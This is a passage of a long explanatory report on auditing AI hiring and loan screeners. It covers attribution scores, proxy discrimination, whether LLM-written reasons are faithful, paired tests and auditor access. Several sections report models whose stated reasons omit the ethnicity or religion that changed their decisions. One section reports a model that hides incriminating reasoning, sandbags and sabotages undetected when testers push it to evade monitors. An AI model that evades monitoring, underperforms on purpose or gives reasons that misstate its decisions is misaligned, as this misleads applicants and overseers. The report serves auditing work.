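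A small experiment with human annotators had similar results. The annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when they saw unsigned occlusion scores and at 0.34 when the scores had signs. They found explanations from a gradient method easiest to interpret, but with those the correlation was only 0.12.

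### What swapping words leaves out

In this experiment, a prediction is unfair if it changes when listed identity words in the comment are swapped. Every test comment contained at least one of these words. The groups are therefore those a comment mentions, and the person who wrote it may belong to neither. The experiment could not detect a classifier that deletes more posts by black users because of their dialect.

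When Wang and colleagues used a shorter list of only pronouns, such as "he" and "her", explanations worked almost as well. That helps someone who can't think of every gendered word. But pronouns are as explicit as the words they replaced, so the result doesn't extend to proxies such as "captured".

Their own figures suggest that swapping identity words can miss large gaps in error rates. One version of BERT was trained on comments with the identity words swapped so that it would learn to ignore them. Its average unfairness for race fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, so it barely reacted to those words. Yet the gap in false positives between comments about black and white people rose from 0.50 points to 5.88, and the gap in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45. The false-negative gaps for gender and religion shrank, so the side effect isn't general. The gaps for race probably grew because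 the comments differ in other words as well.

Anyone who can run the swap also has little need for the explanation. An auditor with a list of identity words and access to the classifier can submit both versions of a text and compare the results, as in a paired test. Explanations might be more useful for finding words that nobody thought to list. An analyst could collect the highest-scoring words from a thousand CVs and check which ones men and women use at different rates. "Captured" might turn up that way. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, because they looked only at the scores of words already on their list.

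### When two proxies hide each other

An audit can go wrong even when the auditor thinks of the right words, as with the CV that listed the women's chess club and Smith College, where either phrase was enough to lower the score. Suppose "men's chess club" affects the score in the same way as neutral wording.

| Phrases on the auditor's list | Unfairness by swapping | Reliance by occlusion | Reliance by Shapley values |
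|---|---|---|---|
| "women's chess club" | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| "women's chess club" and "Smith College" | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |

If only the chess club is on the list, the swap and occlusion both give zero. In an experiment like Wang and colleagues', this CV would count as a success for occlusion, because its low reliance score matches the swap's low unfairness score. Both scores are wrong, because the applicant lost an interview over two signs that she is a woman.

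If the auditor adds Smith College to the list, she swaps both phrases at once and measures the whole effect. Occlusion still gives each phrase a score of zero. Shapley values do best because they give each phrase −0.15 no matter how short the list is. But the auditor must notice a modest score beside the name of a college and know that its undergraduates are all women.

There is some evidence of this outside invented examples. *FairLint-DL* (2026) trained a neural network on tabular data and found that race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received favourable predictions 56% as often as another. The paper attributes this gap to proxies, such as other columns that correlate with race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls the problem correlation laundering. The proxies receive the score that would otherwise go to the protected attribute,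 so the discrimination looks like a preference for neutral features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, goes further and argues that when a proxy and an innocent feature are strongly correlated and about equally useful, an audit that ranks features in a single trained model is no better than tossing a coin. In its example, an audit ranks postcode third, which raises suspicion of discrimination, but after retraining from a different random start, postcode is eighth and income is third. The objection seems weaker than the paper suggests, because the two training runs produce two models that may really depend on different features, and only one of them rejected any given applicant. The example does show that an employer can't rely on last year's ranking after its supplier retrains the classifier.

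### Whether reducing bias changes the explanations

An employer that finds bias will probably have the classifier retrained, which may make the classifier's explanations more or less faithful. In El Kacemi and colleagues' study of human rights judgments, the explanations became less faithful and the classifier became no fairer. During training, a penalty against stereotypes pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two words in each of 38 pairs of opposites. The pairs concerned warmth and competence, two qualities that stereotypes often attribute to groups or deny them.

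With the penalty, the average gap between groups in how often the classifier assigned an article went from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity and from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender. When the researchers kept only the 5% of tokens that SHAP ranked highest, the classifier's probability moved by 0.128 on average without the penalty and by 0.170 with it. The shift was also larger with the penalty when they used integrated gradients to rank the tokens. Comprehensiveness hardly changed.

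The researchers then shuffled the pairs, so that each word had a random partner and the penalty no longer related to stereotypes. The same pattern appeared, so this type of penalty damaged the explanations regardless of what it was supposed to remove.

The intervention failed to reduce bias, so the study can't show what happens to explanations when an intervention succeeds. El Kacemi and colleagues say this still needs testing. The groups are also roughly defined. A judgment counted as concerning a protected gender group if it contained any of 40 keywords, which put 931 documents in the group and 69 outside it. The split by ethnicity, 136 to 864, is more usable.

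### Wording outside the application

A classifier that matches people to jobs may read the job advert as well as the applicant's own text. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested whether the advert's wording affects how a model treats different groups. They asked six small language models to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were almost empty and differed only in an explicit label for gender or race.

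Women scored an average of 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", compared with 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores differed less, at 6.85 and 7.11, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on women disappeared when the researchers showed the models only the job title, but most of it remained when they showed only the description. They located the cause by removing parts of the advert and running the models again, without using token scores.

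For race, they compared adverts that welcomed underrepresented candidates with adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate's label | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

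The phrase "cultural fit" in the advert lowers one candidate's rating by 1.00 and another's by 2.20. Highlighting the CV wouldn't show this difference, because the phrase is in the advert. Highlighting the advert wouldn't show it either, because the phrase would get a single score. To find the difference, someone would have to change the label and the advert together.

The size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the profile gave them nothing but the label to base a decision on. Real CVs rarely state a race, although names and colleges often suggest one.

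### An effect is not yet a wrong

White candidates had the lowest average score under both the inclusive and the "cultural fit" adverts, and scores were closer together under "cultural fit". Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" adverts as penalising non-White candidates, whose scores fell furthest. One could just as well say that non-White candidates received a bonus under the inclusive adverts and lost it under the "cultural fit" ones. They call that bonus "prosocial overcorrection" and say that the term is descriptive, since people disagree about whether such preferences are a bias or a remedy.

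A further experiment helps to separate the two descriptions. The models played job seekers, sometimes with no race given, and rated their own interest in the adverts. Labelling the job seeker as Black raised the average rating from 8.18 to 8.48 for the inclusive advert and lowered it from 7.45 to 6.88 for the "cultural fit" advert. The experiment doesn't settle whether a remedy for past exclusion should be allowed to raise a score, which is a question about justice and, in many countries, about the law.

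A single word can also have a large effect on a classifier without that effect being wrong. Suppose a classifier reads a judgment about a school that put Roma children in separate classes, and the word "Roma" strongly raises the probability it assigns to the article on discrimination. It should, because the case is about how the school treated Roma children. El Kacemi and colleagues use a standard of equal treatment, under which a model's predictions shouldn't differ systematically between legally equivalent cases because of who the parties are. Someone has to decide which cases are legally equivalent to apply this standard, because attribution scores can't determine that.

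In hiring, the corresponding question is what the job requires. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, propose comparing people by aptitude, a property that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. A feature is an unjustified proxy if it makes people of equal aptitude fare differently because of their group. To use this method, an employer would have to define aptitude and supply background knowledge about which features go with which groups. A badly chosen definition could hide the discrimination again. For example, if the employer defined aptitude as similarity to its past managers, and most of those managers were men, the preference for "captured" would look justified.

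The applicant who spent two years caring for her father is a harder case. Testing can show that the words about him lowered her score. If women take such breaks more often than men, the effect falls more heavily on women, even if the classifier treats every carer alike. Under the American four-fifths rule of thumb, a large enough difference in selection rates calls for the employer to show that the criterion is related to the job. Although the same words would be highlighted for either job, the employer might be able to show this for one that needs a recent safety certificate, but would struggle to for one that any experienced warehouse manager could start immediately.

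## Are the reasons that language models write more reliable?

When an employer screens letters by prompting a language model, the model can write its own explanation. For the applicant who looked after her father, it might write, "She has led a small team, but after two years away she lacks recent experience." A recruiter can paste that into an email, and the applicant can answer it more easily than a row of coloured tokens. A written explanation is also cheap to produce, whereas LIME or KernelSHAP could need hundreds of further calls to the supplier's model. Agarwal and colleagues consider gradient methods nearly impossible to use on many of these models, because the models are large and their owners keep them private.

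The model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If it writes the reasons after the label, they can't have influenced the label. The model can draw on internal numbers it computed while reading the letter, so the reasons may be true, but nothing in the process ensures that they are. Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, since models learn from human writing and from human feedback on their answers.

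A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is different because the answer can depend on it. But the letter is still in the prompt, so a phrase in it can affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. Suppose the words about the applicant's father lead the model to write a harsh assessment of her experience, and that assessment leads to a rejection. The reasoning did produce the rejection, but it doesn't show why the assessment was harsh.

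Agarwal and colleagues describe a test in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. This test wouldn't reveal the problem with the harsh assessment, because there the answer does depend on the reasoning. Changing the input would reveal it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that chains of thought often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

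Agarwal and colleagues give an example of such a change. Someone asks a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "plausible" as option B. The model picks B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws.

### Realistic hiring prompts

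In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen real CVs from the IT sector, changing the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the open models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps of about 2% or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and they persisted when phrases about diversity were removed from one company's description.

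Asking for reasons also changed the decisions. With Meta's company description in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to select only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests a yes-or-no prompt and then switches to one that asks for reasons has therefore not tested the classifier it uses.

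Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' justifications in conditions where the gaps were statistically significant. They checked using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female applicants 10% to 11% more often. For 63 CVs, changing the demographic signal changed the decision, but they found no acknowledgement of this in the model's reasoning.

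Removing names from CVs wouldn't be enough to prevent this. When the researchers added a college affiliation to otherwise anonymous CVs, the open models favoured those with a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, over those with a mostly White one, such as Emory.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal representations. They ran each model on simple synthetic texts that differed in race or gender and averaged its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction $u$. While the model screened CVs, they adjusted each list of internal numbers $v$ along that direction:

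$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every text has the same value, $b$, along that direction. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer.

The gaps typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and the method also reduced the gaps caused by college affiliations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Because the change targeted representations of race and gender, its success is good evidence that the models had used information their reasons omitted. But the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. An employer that uses a commercial model through its supplier can't use it.

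### Searching for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might influence someone, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
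3. The model under test writes its reasoning and a decision for each version.
4. The researchers test whether the factor changed the decisions, and a language model checks whether the reasoning cited it.

They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The dataset contained 1,336 CVs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications, though the search often stopped before using all of them.

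To find out whether a factor mattered, the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two versions got different decisions. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the first version, $c$ the number in which it accepted only the second, and $n$ the number of all pairs, then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs of CVs, a model accepts only the version that mentions Spanish in 70 pairs and only the version without it in 30. The effect $\Delta$ is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The test statistic $\chi^2$ is 16, and chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about 6 times in 100,000. The researchers tested many factors for each model, so they required much stronger evidence than the usual 5% level requires.

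They counted a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions. Calling a factor irrelevant counted as citing it, but just repeating a fact from the application didn't.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other, without citing religion in either response. In the rejection, it called the applicant's debt relative to income an insurmountable concern, but in the approval it said that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

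Another pair described a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application listed him as Caucasian, writing that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the loan when the application listed him as African American, writing that the income was strong. If the Caucasian applicant received the explanation for his rejection, he would probably send his payslips, and nothing in it would lead him to suspect that his ethnicity had affected the decision.

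The table gives six of the effects. The last column shows how often the reasoning cited the factor when the decision changed.

| Task and model | Version favoured | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Factor cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 | 2.4% |
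| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Error-free English | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.0 | 1.0% |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 11.8% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicants | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 10.9% |

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on the model and how the CV signalled gender. Five favoured applicants whose CVs presented them as Black, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Across all three tasks, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Amazon's tool, by contrast, disadvantaged women.

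All 52 effects passed McNemar's test, but only 35 have a 95% interval that excludes zero. This is probably because the method used for the intervals is designed for two independent groups and ignores the pairing.

A single pair with different decisions is weak evidence, even one as striking as the janitor's. The models choose tokens partly at random, and each version received only one response, so some decisions would have differed even between identical applications. For ethnicity, the effect and its p-value imply roughly 150 pairs with different decisions, about 120 favouring the minority version and 30 the other. If random differences favour each version equally often, they explain about 60 of these pairs. That leaves about 90 due to the ethnicity label, but the reasoning cited ethnicity in only two or three.

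The evidence about religion is less clear. The same calculation gives about 350 pairs with different decisions. The religion label explains about 90 of them, and the reasoning cited religion in about 44. Even if the model had cited religion every time it mattered, it would have done so in only about a quarter of the pairs. That is below the 30% threshold, so the researchers would still have counted religion as unmentioned. A result just under the threshold therefore doesn't show that the reasoning left something out, though results of 1% or 2% are much more convincing.

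### What "bias" means here

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic change in decisions that an attribute causes. They warn that a factor their method detects is a candidate for further audit, not proof of discrimination. Speaking Spanish, for instance, might be useful in some jobs even if the advert doesn't ask for it. It is harder to see why a borrower's formal tone should matter to a loan decision. The direction of an effect may depend on other features of the applications. The hiring tests covered only software engineering jobs.

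A model with few unmentioned factors may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had two unmentioned factors in hiring and none in admissions, largely because it often discussed applicants' demographics. In one comparison, it mentioned a race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often added that such factors were irrelevant. The researchers' rule counted those denials as mentions, even though the factor could still have affected the decision.

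The method itself seems fairly reliable. When the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 40 hidden preferences, the method found 34 of them. It also correctly excluded all 40 preferences that they had instructed the model to state openly. But it can't find a factor that no person or language model proposed.

Training a model to reason step by step may not make the reasons it writes more reliable. On the loan task, QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training. The biases were different, so a supplier that replaces one model with the other would have to search for them again.

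### When models pick the right words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked four Llama and Mistral models whether film reviews in English, Danish and Italian were positive, and whether English news articles contained signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to list the words that supported its answer. They compared these rationales with the words that people had marked and with the words scored highest by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens.

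They tested faithfulness by masking the words in each rationale, much as comprehensiveness does. The models' own rationales did about as well as the other two kinds, and they agreed with people's choices much better than relevance propagation did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three of the four models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on the English reviews, while relevance propagation was mostly close to zero. Agreement was lower on forced labour, between 0.06 and 0.44.

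The comparison may make the models' rationales look better than they are. Relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to words in the instructions instead of the review or article, which limited how much the answer could change when the words it chose in the text were masked. Without a length limit, the models also returned about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%.

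People's rationales were about as faithful as the models' own, even though the annotators knew nothing about how these models worked and could only mark good reasons for the label. Their choices were faithful because, in a film review, words such as "boring" are both a good reason to call the review negative and probably what led the model to do so. A model can also produce faithful rationales by naming good reasons, without using any information about its own computation.

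The hiring and loan experiments looked for cases where the respectable reason for a decision differs from its actual cause. "The income is suspiciously high" is a respectable reason to reject a loan, unlike "the applicant is Caucasian." A method that produces respectable reasons will do well on film reviews and badly on the janitor's application, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Masking the words listed in a rationale tests whether they affected the decision, not whether the list is complete. If the model's rationale for rejecting the janitor were "annual income of $156,564", masking the figure might well change the decision, and the rationale would pass the test even though it omitted his ethnicity. Brandl and Eberle also asked for rationales only after correct answers, so their results don't show how models explain their mistakes, which are the decisions people most need to contest.

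### Checking a written reason

An employer can check some written reasons against the application, such as a claim that a letter mentions no forklift licence. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among possible answers to quiz questions and explain what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

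Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and ran the model again. In one experiment with three small models, cases where only this sentence changed the choice were 3.57 times as common as cases where only an irrelevant sentence did. So the stated reasons sometimes mattered. But the effect was not clear with three other models, or with the original three when the quiz had six options instead of four. Quiz answers are also much simpler than job applications.

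The same test would work for the forklift licence. The employer could add one to the letter, even if the applicant doesn't have one, and rerun the classifier. If adding it repeatedly changes the decision, the licence mattered. If it doesn't, the missing licence may still have been one of several obstacles, so this result alone wouldn't show that the stated reason was false.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer open models on 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. They removed three required qualifications from CVs and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the missing evidence 87% of the time, but MiniMax-M3 did so only 26% of the time. A written assessment from MiniMax-M3 could credit an applicant with skills that her CV never mentions. The researchers also found that the models' decisions and stated reasons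 often conflicted. A recruiter can detect these failures by reading, but a reason that agrees with both the CV and the decision can still misstate what caused the decision.

### Whether newer models are different

Suppliers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, and the size of the effects may have changed. Roy and colleagues found that names suggesting caste in India, or race and ethnicity in the United States, had no significant overall effect on scores. But individual scores could differ sharply. For one IT job, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. These differences went in both directions, so they may be largely random. That would matter to the applicant who got 55, because a paragraph about her skills can't explain a gap caused by chance or by her name.

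At least some later models still seem to leave things out in their reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined cases where models were supposed to choose activities at random. The choices were biased, but the models rarely acknowledged this in their reasoning and usually presented the choices as random or as their best attempt at randomness.

OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and reports that it violates safety restrictions less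 often than Sol. The findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, an instruction that employers wouldn't give. They don't show that Astra gives job applicants less complete reasons, but they give little reason to assume that better models will give more complete ones. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

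The design of future models could make those chains even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read the steps of a model's reasoning at all. Such a model could still write a fluent explanation for every rejection.

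## What can an auditor establish, and with what access?

Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, applied to 82 residency programmes, where American doctors train after graduating, for the 2025–26 season. He had good grades, at least ten published papers and warm references, but programmes kept rejecting him, and he received no explanation. He suspected that software had marked him down because of how his record described three leaves of absence. Todd Feathers reported the case for Wired, and the technology site Futurism and the legal site Mondaq retold it.

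Markey has ankylosing spondylitis, an autoimmune disease that once left him unable to walk for six months, but his applications described his leaves of absence as "voluntary" or taken for "personal reasons". Many programmes review applications on Cortex, a dashboard made by the company Thalamus. Markey compared different wordings using sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text sounds. He also generated 6,000 synthetic applicants and used AI coding tools to rebuild a screening system from Thalamus's patents. By these accounts, applications did much better when they gave the medical reason for a leave than when they used the vaguer wording.

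He tested his own reconstruction of the system. A patent describes what a company wants to protect, and the product it sells may leave parts out or work differently. Futurism nevertheless wrote that he had found "compelling evidence" of how the tool grades applications, and Mondaq presented the wording as the reason for his rejections.

Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicants that season. Its partner, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), also says that Thalamus doesn't use AI to score, sort or reject applications. According to the AAMC, Cortex extracts grades from transcripts and reads personal statements for signs of interest in an academic career. So the product did include a text classifier, but nobody has shown that it assesses leaves of absence. This account comes from the company and its partner.

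Five of the 82 programmes told Wired that they weren't using Cortex, which leaves 77 unaccounted for. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) reported in October that about 10% of programmes had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. If Markey's programmes were typical, about eight of them had done so by then, although the season had only just begun.

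A leave of absence can also hurt an applicant when no software is involved. Medical Xpress (2024) reported a study in which 3.7% of students who had taken no leave failed to get a place, compared with 20.3% of those who had. The figures don't show why. Programme directors may hold leaves against applicants, or students who take them may have other difficulties. Markey later emailed programmes directly and received ten offers, presumably of interviews. Some programmes had evidently overlooked a strong candidate, which a tired human reader could have done as easily as a classifier.

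### What each kind of access shows

To find out what Cortex did with his application, Markey needed access that he didn't have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access lets her inspect and alter the model's internal numbers, and grey-box access gives her some of them. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and how the deployer uses it.

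| What the auditor has | What she can establish | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation from the deployer | What the deployer claims about one decision | Whether the claim is true |
| The ability to submit many texts | How the output changes when the text changes | How the system treats texts she didn't try, and what staff do with the output |
| The deployer's records | Which version ran, what it returned, what the cut-off was and who acted on it | Why the model returned that output |
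| The model itself | What information it represents internally, and what happens when she alters it | How the deployer used it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It also describes stronger access as bringing the auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Markey had to attempt a reproduction without any access, so he couldn't check it against the original. The paper also says that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the deployer lets the auditor query the same version, with the same settings, that it uses on applicants.

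Casper and colleagues think an auditor needs more than queries. There are too many possible texts to try them all, and without further assumptions, the results for the texts she tries guarantee nothing about the rest. With queries alone, she can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but she can't prove that there is none.

Querying a system also doesn't show which part of it failed. Early in Markey's season, Cortex displayed some wrong grades. Thalamus blamed text-recognition software that had misread poor or misaligned scans. Someone who sees only the wrong grade can't tell whether the software misread it, a later step converted it badly, or the medical school sent the wrong one.

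White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal numbers as well as its outputs. Suppose she wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can query it and collect conversations in which it doesn't. Casper and colleagues suggest that she could also try to predict the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. She could similarly test whether a hiring model's internal numbers reveal that a letter mentions a leave. But these methods are imperfect, and a failed search may only mean that she searched badly. Even if she succeeds, the information about the leave may not affect the model's score.

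One of these kinds of access can't substitute for another. An auditor with all of a model's weights still can't see that the recruiter opened only the top fifty letters. In Markey's case, the most useful evidence would probably be a log of which programmes opened his file in Cortex, what the screen displayed and which filters they had set. Mondaq reports that he requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law, which was a sensible first step.

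A company's public statements are a poor substitute for such records. In September 2025, Thalamus' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed only grade normalisation under what the company's AI does, although the AAMC describes AI reading personal statements for the same season. The company's Thalamus AI Hub page states that no AI features are currently in use in Cortex, then lists two. This may just be careless editing, but an auditor who relied on the website for a list of systems could have missed the only classifier that reads applicants' prose.

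The company's measurements need the same scrutiny. Thalamus reported that its extracted grades were more than 99.3% accurate after corrections, using a validation set of about 20,000 grades. An error rate of 0.7% would mean about 140 wrong grades in that set. Thalamus also counted only ten reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries. But applicants, who are the most likely to notice a mistake, had little chance to report one because the portal that will show them their extracted grades was still being planned.

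### A small paired test

An auditor who can query a system can run a paired test of the kind Arcuschin and colleagues automated. Suppose she is testing a screening classifier with 200 applications that mention a leave of absence. She makes two versions of each, one saying the leave was for "personal reasons" and the other saying it was for "medical treatment".

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
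| Both versions pass | 90 |
| Neither version passes | 80 |
| Only "medical treatment" passes | 24 |
| Only "personal reasons" passes | 6 |

The medical version passes 114 times (57%) and the personal version 96 times (48%), a difference of 9 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 14). The two versions get different results in 30 pairs, and the medical version is the one that passes in 24 of them. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1 test in 700. This is good evidence that the wording affects how this version of the classifier treats applications like these.

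Suppose an applicant wrote "personal reasons" and the classifier rejected her. Of the 104 personal versions that failed, 80 also failed with the medical wording. If all the auditor knows is that she resembles the people in the test, there is only a 23% chance (24 in 104) that she would have passed with the medical wording. The chance is lower still if the classifier's outputs are partly random. In six pairs, the personal version passed and the medical one failed, which suggests that about six of the 24 opposite results were also due to randomness. That leaves 18 in 104, or 17%.

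The auditor can do much better by testing both versions of the applicant's own letter, several times if the outputs vary. This requires the version of the classifier that assessed the letter. The test would show whether the wording changed the classifier's output, but the employer's decision might have been the same if a recruiter read every letter carefully. Markey would have had to show that a programme used the software, that the software assessed his leave, and that the assessment affected what the programme did. His reconstruction is relevant only to the second point, and only if the product resembles the patent.

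An average can also hide effects on individuals. If the 30 pairs had split 15 to 15, the wording might have made no difference, or it might have helped some applicants and harmed as many others. So the test can neither prove nor rule out that the wording harmed a particular applicant.

### Making the pairs differ in only one way

Markey's "personal reasons" wording is vaguer than the version that gives a diagnosis, may sound less positive, and doesn't disclose an illness. Any of these differences could lead a classifier to favor the medical version, and an employer that wanted to correct the classifier would need to know which one did.

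*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) shows how much work it takes to avoid such confusion. The researchers tested whether language models favour job applicants who trust AI. They had a model rewrite each CV's introduction in two versions, one expressing trust in AI and the other scepticism, while keeping the facts the same and the length close to the original. Both versions kept a professional tone, so sceptics asked for verification and human oversight instead of attacking AI. Before the rewriting, the researchers discarded CVs that already mentioned AI or lacked an introduction of 50 to 500 words. This left 566 of 2,484 CVs, so the cleaner comparison covers less than a quarter of the original collection.

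The form of the question can produce a false finding even when the pairs of CVs are good. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine language models on 620 altered CVs, warns that a model forced to choose between two CVs may pick whichever comes first or looks more complete. An auditor could mistake either tendency for prejudice. She can guard against this by swapping the order, allowing the answer "no difference" and including some pairs of identical CVs, which reveal a fault in the test if the model picks the first.

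In the same research, models got the maximum score of 1.000 when demographic clues were prominent, and differed meaningfully only when the clues were faint. An employer choosing between suppliers could wrongly conclude from a test that uses only prominent clues that their products are all alike.

### When the giver and the receiver want different things

In these tests, the auditor produces her own evidence. If she relies instead on explanations the employer supplies, she depends on a party that may not want her to find problems.

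Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has reason to offer one that is hard to challenge. Their argument has four main steps:

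1. When people ask for an explanation of a decision about them, the organisation that gives it usually has opposed interests.
2. An explanation helps people contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
3. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so different methods can each produce a defensible explanation.
4. The organisation chooses the method and its settings, so it can pick an explanation that suits it without anyone being able to tell.

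They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't serve the purposes for which the law requires them. When they compared four methods on the same prediction, the methods gave different explanations, as in the earlier diabetes example.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who tests an explanation can at best check whether it is consistent with the decision. They think the explanation becomes redundant in most cases, because she would do better to test the decisions directly. The paired test supports this view, since it established something about the classifier without using an explanation.

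The argument is weaker where interests overlap. A hospital whose faulty filter keeps rejecting good doctors wants to know about it. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that people have more reason to tell the truth in a long relationship than in a single exchange. A supplier that has to answer to the same regulator every year therefore has more reason to be truthful than a bank that will never see the customer again.

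The claim that there is no single true reason is right about how to divide credit between features. But whether an application passes once the wording changes is a fact that doesn't depend on the explanation method. There are many such facts, though, and the organisation can choose which one to mention. Bordt and colleagues limit their technical discussion to tabular data and to explanations of single decisions. Their conclusion seems right for explanations that a deployer selects and nobody checks, and much less damaging to explanations that an auditor computes herself as clues to what to test.

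### Who controls the test

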